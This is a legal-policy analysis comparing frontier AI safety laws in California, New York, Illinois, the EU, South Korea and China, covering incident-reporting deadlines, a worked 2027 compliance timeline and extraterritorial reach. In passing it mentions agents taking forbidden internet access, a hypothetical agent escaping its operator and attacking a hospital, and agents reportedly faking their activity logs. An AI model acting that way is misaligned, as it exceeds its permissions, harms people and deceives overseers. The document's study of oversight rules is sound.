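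The strongest objection to regulating only the largest companies is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such growth would spread scarce regulators over models no longer at the frontier. Yet a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-level rules might be inadequate if such abilities spread to smaller companies. They say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they suggest investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure.

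The choice therefore depends partly on the danger. For a model that deceives its developer or helps to train its successor, it makes sense to place duties on the leading companies, because the newest abilities appear there first. For help with weapons, a fixed model threshold has the advantage of still applying after the leading models have become more capable.

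## Reporting deadlines compared, with one model followed through all the laws

Most of the duties compared so far must be met before or at release. After release, the most urgent duty is to report an incident, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Rule | What has happened | First report due within | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
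| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that it occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | learns facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| All three states | Incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers the risk |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
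| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| South Korea (draft notice) | Safety incident | 24 hours | learns of the incident |

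AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which sets California's reporting deadlines. The New York and Illinois deadlines, set out in the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, apply from 1 January 2027. New York has the same 24-hour tier as California, although CSIS contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's tiered deadlines. A developer can meet the 24-hour deadline by telling any appropriate authority, such as the police, so the state office that handles AI incidents may not learn of an incident until the ordinary report arrives.

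The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the EU periods by type of harm and has no shorter period for a continuing danger to life. If a model has contributed to a death and could soon cause another, the developer may have 24 hours to report in the three states but ten days in the EU, unless the incident also involves a cyberattack or critical infrastructure.

A company that hasn't signed the code has no fixed number of days to report a serious incident. Recital 115 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for a report "without undue delay". Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover incidents with high-risk AI systems but not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins finds that, even for signatories, the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

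South Korea's 24-hour deadline comes from a draft and could change. China's filing rules apply before launch, but a general cybersecurity rule sets much shorter deadlines for incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and other network operators have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities*. That rule would cover an attack on an AI company's network more clearly than a dangerous answer from its model.

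### What starts the clock

None of the periods in the table starts when the incident happens. This is fair to developers, who may not learn of an incident for months. Anthropic found its 2026 test incidents in July, when it reviewed old evaluation runs, and the earliest dated from April. But a developer that doesn't look for incidents will rarely discover one, so its reporting period may never start.

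The EU code requires signatories to check sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases for incidents, and to tell users and business customers about any direct channels for reporting them. The state laws require a large developer only to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, though members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

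The rules also differ in how certain the developer must be that an incident occurred before the reporting period starts. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence on Friday 1 October 2027 that the company lost control of a model and someone was injured as a result. The company confirms this on 22 October. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on Monday 4 October because the evidence supports a reasonable belief that the incident occurred. In California, it is due on 16 October if the engineer's finding counts as discovery, but on 6 November if only the confirmation does.

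The starting event can therefore matter more than the length of the deadline. If New York counted its 72 hours from confirmation, the report would be due on 25 October, nine days later than under a 15-day deadline counted from the first evidence.

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A developer could argue for the later date because the legislature protected employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" something is wrong, but used no such phrase for incident reports. The state could answer that this reading would reward developers for investigating slowly and conflicts with the law's stated aim of informing authorities promptly.

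Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's standard requires action even when nobody has confirmed the harm. New York's text also mentions a "determination", and a developer might claim that it can wait until it has made one. The better reading is that the deadline runs from a reasonable belief or a determination, whichever comes first, since a company will normally have a reasonable belief before it reaches a formal conclusion. Illinois avoided the question by dropping the determination. However, both states start the 24-hour deadline at discovery, which is a more lenient trigger, even though this is the most urgent report.

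The EU code is unclear about whether suspicion is enough to start its reporting deadlines. The deadlines apply even if a developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but they start when the developer becomes "aware" of the model's involvement. A developer could argue that suspicion isn't awareness. The AI Office could reply that, on that reading, the code would have little reason to mention suspicion.

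It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. At OpenAI, staff noticed agents' forbidden internet access in late May 2026, but leaders still had not recognized its significance on 5 July. If that incident had been reportable, a clock based on facts known to any employee might have started in May, while one based on senior managers' understanding would have started at least five weeks later.

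### Follow-up reports

A first report to a state can be short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

The EU code has more reporting requirements. The first report must cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response, but the developer can note anything it doesn't yet know. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

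An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so the developer has some control over when the 60 days begin. If it delays those measures, it must keep sending updates every four weeks. South Korea's draft would instead require two follow-ups, seven and 15 days after the first report, even if the investigation is unfinished.

### One model from budget to release

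Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 plans its first frontier model. It has signed the EU code, and its staff in California, New York and Illinois work on the model. On 1 March 2027 it sets a training budget of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It trains the model at a constant rate for 100 days from 1 April, begins using it for internal research on 20 July and releases it worldwide, including in China, on 15 September.

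The run uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the time to each threshold is:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^24) = 2.5 days

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^24) = 25 days

The model passes the EU threshold around midday on 3 April and the American and Korean threshold at the end of 25 April. But the EU notice is due by 15 March, two weeks after the budget decision and 17 days before training starts. If the two weeks started only when the model passed the threshold, the notice would be due on 17 April. A developer that had reserved enough chips in January might have known earlier that its model would pass the threshold, which would make the notice due sooner.

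The table assumes that the developer uses all the time it has.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Budget decision | Nothing yet |
| 15 March | Two weeks after the decision | Notice to the European Commission |
| 1 April | Training starts | Published framework (California and New York); disclosure statements to New York's office and Illinois's emergency agency |
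| 3 April | Run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new |
| 12 April | Four weeks after the EU notice | Confirmed framework under the EU code |
| 19 April | Five business days later | Copy of that framework to the EU's AI Office |
| 25 April | Run passes 10^26 FLOP | South Korea's safety duties may begin, with no set date for submitting results |
| 9 July | Training ends | Nothing new |
| About 15 July | Two months before launch | Application to China's internet regulator, at Beijing's average filing time |
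| 20 July | Internal use starts | Risk review under the framework if the use is extensive |
| 15 September | Worldwide release | Published transparency report (three states); model report to the AI Office; EU documentation and training summary; South Korea's safety duties at the latest |
| 29 September | Ten working days after launch | Algorithm filing in China |

The developer could also give the US government access from 16 August, 30 days before release, but that is voluntary.

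### The longest stretch without a required notice

After the AI Office receives the framework on 19 April, the developer doesn't have to tell any American or European authority anything new until 15 September. This 149-day gap is the longest in the timeline. It covers the last 81 days of training and all 57 days of internal use before release, when the developer learns most about what the model can do. The Chinese application falls within this gap and shortens the longest period without a notice to any authority to 87 days, but a developer that skipped the Chinese market would go the full 149 days without one.

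The states' summaries of internal-use risks should cover this period, but they may fall due too early or too late to do so. The laws require a summary every three months but don't set the date of the first. If the developer counts from 1 April, when it becomes a large frontier developer, summaries are due on 1 July and 1 October. On 1 July internal use has not begun, and by 1 October the public has the model. If the developer counts from the start of internal use, the first summary is due on 20 October. A developer with an older frontier model would already be sending summaries, so one might fall due between July and September.

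Executive Order 14110 would have shortened the stretch. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's compute threshold mirrors the order's, so the order would have covered this run too. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, the developer would have had to file its first notice by 15 April, a month after the EU deadline, assuming it had no plans for the run in January. BIS would then have sent questions on security and testing, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. Another notice would have been due on 15 July, just after training ended. Even without the Chinese application, the longest stretch would have been 87 days, or 62 if BIS had sent its questions on the day of the first notice.

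The order might also have required the developer to report the computing cluster. The run averages about 4.6 × 10^19 operations a second. If the chips achieve half their peak speed, the cluster's theoretical peak is about 9.3 × 10^19, just below the order's threshold of 10^20. If they achieve 30 percent of their peak speed, the cluster's peak is about 1.5 × 10^20, and the developer would have had to report it.

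### The incident of 1 October

On Friday 1 October, the developer discovers that an agent running on its model escaped its operator's control and broke into a German hospital's network. The attack disrupted treatment and injured a patient. The states' 24-hour deadline doesn't apply because the attack is over and no imminent danger remains.

| Date | Report due |
|---|---|
| 2 October | First report to South Korea's ministry, if the draft notice covers an incident abroad |
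| 4 October | Reports to New York's office, and to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| 6 October | First report to the EU's AI Office |
| 9 October | Initial response to South Korea's ministry |
| 16 October | Report to California's emergency office |
| 17 October | Cause and prevention plan to South Korea's ministry |
| 3 November | First four-weekly update to the AI Office |
| 9 January 2028 | Final report to the AI Office, if the developer resolves the incident on 10 November |

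The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois run over a weekend, while California's office may not receive a report until 12 days after they expire. The AI Office's deadline would be earlier, on 3 October, if the attack counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The developer's deadline for a delayed model report is also 6 October, 15 business days after release. The AI Office could therefore receive the first report of the harm on the same day as the full evidence for releasing the model.

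The public may learn much less, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised, combined information. California and New York could include this incident in their annual reports from 1 January 2028, but Illinois's first report isn't due until January 2029.

### Whether short deadlines produce useful reports

A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a company needs time after a cyberattack to establish its nature and scope, according to openparliament.ca. The witness still defended a 72-hour deadline, stressing that it ran from when the company became aware of the attack and that it followed a 2022 American law on critical infrastructure.

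Several cybersecurity rules deal with this by splitting the report into stages. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. A UK cybersecurity bill, described in the government's *Incident reporting*, also has companies start with a "light-touch" notice. These designs show what legislators consider workable, but they don't show that shorter deadlines make reports more accurate.

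Most of the AI rules have only part of this structure. New York and Illinois require a quick notice but no final account, so their officials might receive a few sentences on the third day and nothing afterwards. The EU code requires the full account but no brief early warning, and companies must already describe the chain of events in their first report. South Korea's draft has every stage, but it allows little more than two weeks to explain the cause. A better combination would be New York's 72-hour notice followed by the EU's regular updates and final report. New York's office could probably require this by rule.

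The comparison with cybersecurity has limits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) separates harms that an AI system causes from attacks in which outsiders compromise the system, while acknowledging that the two can be related. A company reporting a cyberattack is usually its victim, whereas an AI developer may be reporting harm that its own product caused, which gives it more reason to delay. That strengthens the case for starting the clock at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The EU code tries to reduce the fear of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

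A low standard of certainty can produce false alarms. The three states should get few of them, because most reportable incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage. The EU's categories are broader, so its AI Office will probably have more weak reports to sort through. Very short deadlines, such as China's one hour, make sense only if officials can act on a report with almost no detail. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 and may be unable to respond over a weekend.

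The quality of a report also depends on records the developer made before the incident, because a longer deadline can't restore missing logs. The European Commission warns in the code that relevant information is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents reportedly faked parts of their own activity logs, so a developer also needs records that its models can't alter.

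## Why laws tied to the market reach developers abroad

The developer in the 2027 timeline has its staff in California, New York and Illinois, yet the first authority it must notify is the European Commission. EU officials can set the terms on which the finished model is sold in Europe, even though they have no power to enter an American data centre and see what is training there. A company that wants European customers must meet those terms wherever it works.

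A duty that starts at release can also give officials information about earlier stages. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer to document its model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", as the European Commission quotes it. A foreign developer that kept no records during training would struggle to write this documentation at release. Assessors in China also examine records of how a company sampled its data sources, which it may have done in another country a year earlier. In both cases, officials mostly see the developer's own account, and only after the work it describes is done.

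### Developers outside the European Union

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, regardless of where they are established or where their chips and staff are located. In practice, even the notice due before training depends on the market, because a developer that never supplies its model in the Union does not become the model's provider.

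*Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps copies of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative finds or suspects that the developer is breaking the act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This could warn the Office early, although the developer chooses the representative. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

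The developer must appoint a representative later than it must give notice. The developer of the example model must give notice by 4 May, but if it launches in Europe on 1 December, it can wait almost seven more months to appoint a representative in the Union.

A developer that sells only outside Europe can still fall under the act. Suppose the developer licenses the example model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in France. In the European Commission's view, the model reaches the Union market when the program does. The American developer is then the provider, even though it has no European customers of its own.

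The developer can prevent this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", both the Union market and the model's use in products meant for that market. If the Canadian company sells the program in France anyway, it becomes the provider and has to assess the systemic risks of a model whose training it never saw. Few companies would want to do that, so a clear exclusion will probably keep the model out of most European products.

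### South Korea, China and the US states

South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. It requires a foreign company with no office in the country to appoint a local representative if the company had worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $670 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative's tasks include submitting the results of the company's safety work under Article 32. A smaller foreign company can have the same safety duties without having to appoint a representative in Korea.

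If a service offered from abroad breaks China's Interim Measures, Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other authorities take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The Interim Measures don't require a local representative, and the state has less need of one because it can cut off access without the foreign company's cooperation.

Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". This limit can change the stage at which the duties start. Suppose a large French company with no staff in New York starts training the example model on 1 June 2027 and offers it to New Yorkers on 1 December. If this is its first frontier model, it needs a framework in December, whereas a competitor training the same model in Manhattan needs one in June. The Illinois duty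 to file a disclosure statement has a similar limit.

The California Legislature put no territorial limit in SB 53. Read literally, it would require the French company to publish a framework on 1 June even if the company had no connection with California. The digest printed with SB 53 describes an earlier state law on training data that covers systems made "publicly available to Californians", so legislators had a model for a narrower scope but didn't use it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that SB 53 may apply outside the state.

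California courts, however, presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly meant it to. Gluck notes that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint beyond the state's borders, but offering other governments a law to copy doesn't show that California meant to regulate a laboratory in Paris. A court also couldn't hear the Attorney General's case without some link between the company and California. SB 53 therefore most likely covers companies that work in California or serve customers there.

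The difference may hardly matter for American companies. DLA Piper (2025) thought it unclear whether any developer would fall under only one of the two states' laws, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

| Law | What connects a foreign developer to it | Local representative | Model trained and used only abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplying the model on the Union market, directly or inside another company's product | Required before market placement | Outside, unless internal use counts as market placement |
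| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | Required above a certain size | Probably outside, unless it affects Koreans |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the mainland public | Not required | Outside |
| New York's RAISE Act | A model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Not required, but the company must name contacts | Outside |
| California's SB 53 | None stated | Not required | Inside on a literal reading, but hard to enforce |

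### Late releases, open weights and unreleased models

A company can respond to a market rule by staying out of the market. Meta's terms for its image-processing Llama 3.2 models (2024) and for Llama 4 (2025) gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but Europeans could still use products that others had built on these models. An American firm could therefore put Llama 4 into a product and sell it in Europe, and the European Commission could argue that Meta had not clearly excluded the EU market.

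Other companies have released products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to EU users at the end of February 2025. These cases show that companies can separate Europe from other markets, but they are poor evidence about the effect of the AI Act's duties for models, which didn't apply until August 2025. Google's delay followed questions from Ireland's data protection regulator, and Meta was also in a dispute over using Europeans' personal data for training.

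Releasing a model later in Europe than elsewhere also protects Europeans only in part. Someone in a country where the model is already available can use it to attack a European hospital while the developer is still preparing its European documents.

Published weights are even harder to keep within borders. The EU treats offering a model for public download as placing it on the market, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights as part of its business has the same duties there as an American one. Those duties can be hard to enforce. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model weights and run them on their own computers.

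State authorities have even fewer means of enforcing their laws abroad. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) argues that the state has no practical way to get records or penalties from a Chinese developer without a US presence, and raises the question of whether the act therefore burdens American companies but not their rivals. The first point is true of a laboratory with no American staff or assets, though some of the companies the paper names, such as Alibaba Cloud, operate in the United States. The competitive harm is probably small, because the act mostly requires documents that leading American developers already write.

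None of the market conditions reaches a company that doesn't release its model. From a European point of view, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was trained and used inside a foreign company. South Korea's test might reach such a case more easily, because an intrusion that harmed Korean users would be conduct abroad with effects in Korea. The ministry would still have to show that Article 32 covered a model OpenAI had never provided to anyone.

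### Whether a state may regulate commerce elsewhere

Developers also have a constitutional argument against the American state laws. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. From this power, courts have inferred a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on what states may do to that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for an industry group, applies this limit to AI laws. The Justice Department's AI task force can sue states on this ground, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

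A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or unduly burden interstate commerce. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws discriminates against out-of-state businesses. A challenger therefore has to argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce is too heavy for its local benefits, or that the state is regulating conduct beyond its borders.

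The leading case on state laws that affect conduct outside the state is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or stop selling to Californian customers. They asked the Court for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state.

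All nine justices rejected that rule. In the older cases the farmers relied on, states had tried to protect their own businesses. New York, for example, had banned the sale of milk that dealers bought in other states for less than New York's minimum price. California's pork law applied equally to farmers in every state. The farmers also lost their claim that the law's burden outweighed its benefits. The justices disagreed about why, but most thought courts should keep weighing the two.

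*Ross* helps New York most. New York's law attaches to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. A company whose only tie to the state is sales can avoid the law by no longer selling there, just as the pork producers in *Ross* could stop selling in California. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of a state's internet rules should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state its users are in. A developer that can identify and block users in New York can avoid the state's law.

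California's position is weaker if it applies SB 53 literally. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork rule from a law in an earlier case that directly regulated transactions outside the state between people with no connection to it. A developer with no staff or users in California could argue that SB 53 also regulates activity unconnected to the state, and that it can't avoid the law by leaving a market it was never in. A court could avoid the problem by reading SB 53 as limited to companies with a real link to California.

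The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* objects that AI differs from pork because developing and deploying it involves interstate commerce and speech much more closely. The objection has some force, since a farmer can raise some pigs to Californian standards, while a developer can't affordably train a separate frontier model for each state. But the three frontier laws don't require different models, and a developer can use one framework in all three states. The objection would be stronger against a state that dictated how a model answers.

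xAI made a claim of that kind in April 2026, in its suit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. It argued that Colorado was regulating conduct elsewhere because the law applied to any system that affected even one resident, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block notes that the Justice Department's complaint in the case didn't mention effects on other states. Colorado had repealed the law by July, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, so the case is unlikely to settle the question for the frontier laws.

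The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* points out that the ban on regulating beyond a state's borders also rests on other parts of the Constitution, including the Import-Export Clause. *Ross* may therefore not settle the question, even for New York.

### One worldwide practice or several

Companies sometimes follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere they operate. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules are European, and argues that it depends partly on whether a company can cheaply treat markets differently. For a frontier model, whether a company can do so depends on the stage of development.

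A model usually has one training run and one set of weights before release, so if a developer filters training data for China, secures the weights for the EU or runs a test halfway through training, users everywhere get the resulting model. Treating markets separately can be difficult after release too, as Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed.

Blocking a country is much easier than checking each user's nationality, as the European delays show. Developers can also write separate documents for different jurisdictions, as OpenAI has done with a framework for the EU code alongside its Preparedness Framework. The two frameworks may rely on many of the same tests, but a commitment in the EU one doesn't automatically protect American users.

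Lawmakers have reduced the need for separate practices by copying one another. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* describes New York's alignment with California as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Similar laws make a single compliance programme cheaper, but they are evidence of how legislators behave more than of how companies do. Many developers' safety policies also predate these laws, so a uniform policy today doesn't prove that a foreign law caused it.

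There is stronger evidence that developers split releases by market than that they split earlier steps, and this limits what a country gains from another's rules. Suppose a developer launches the example model in the United States on 1 December and in the EU on 1 March. It could leave the EU code's full risk assessment until February, when Americans would already have been using the model for two months.
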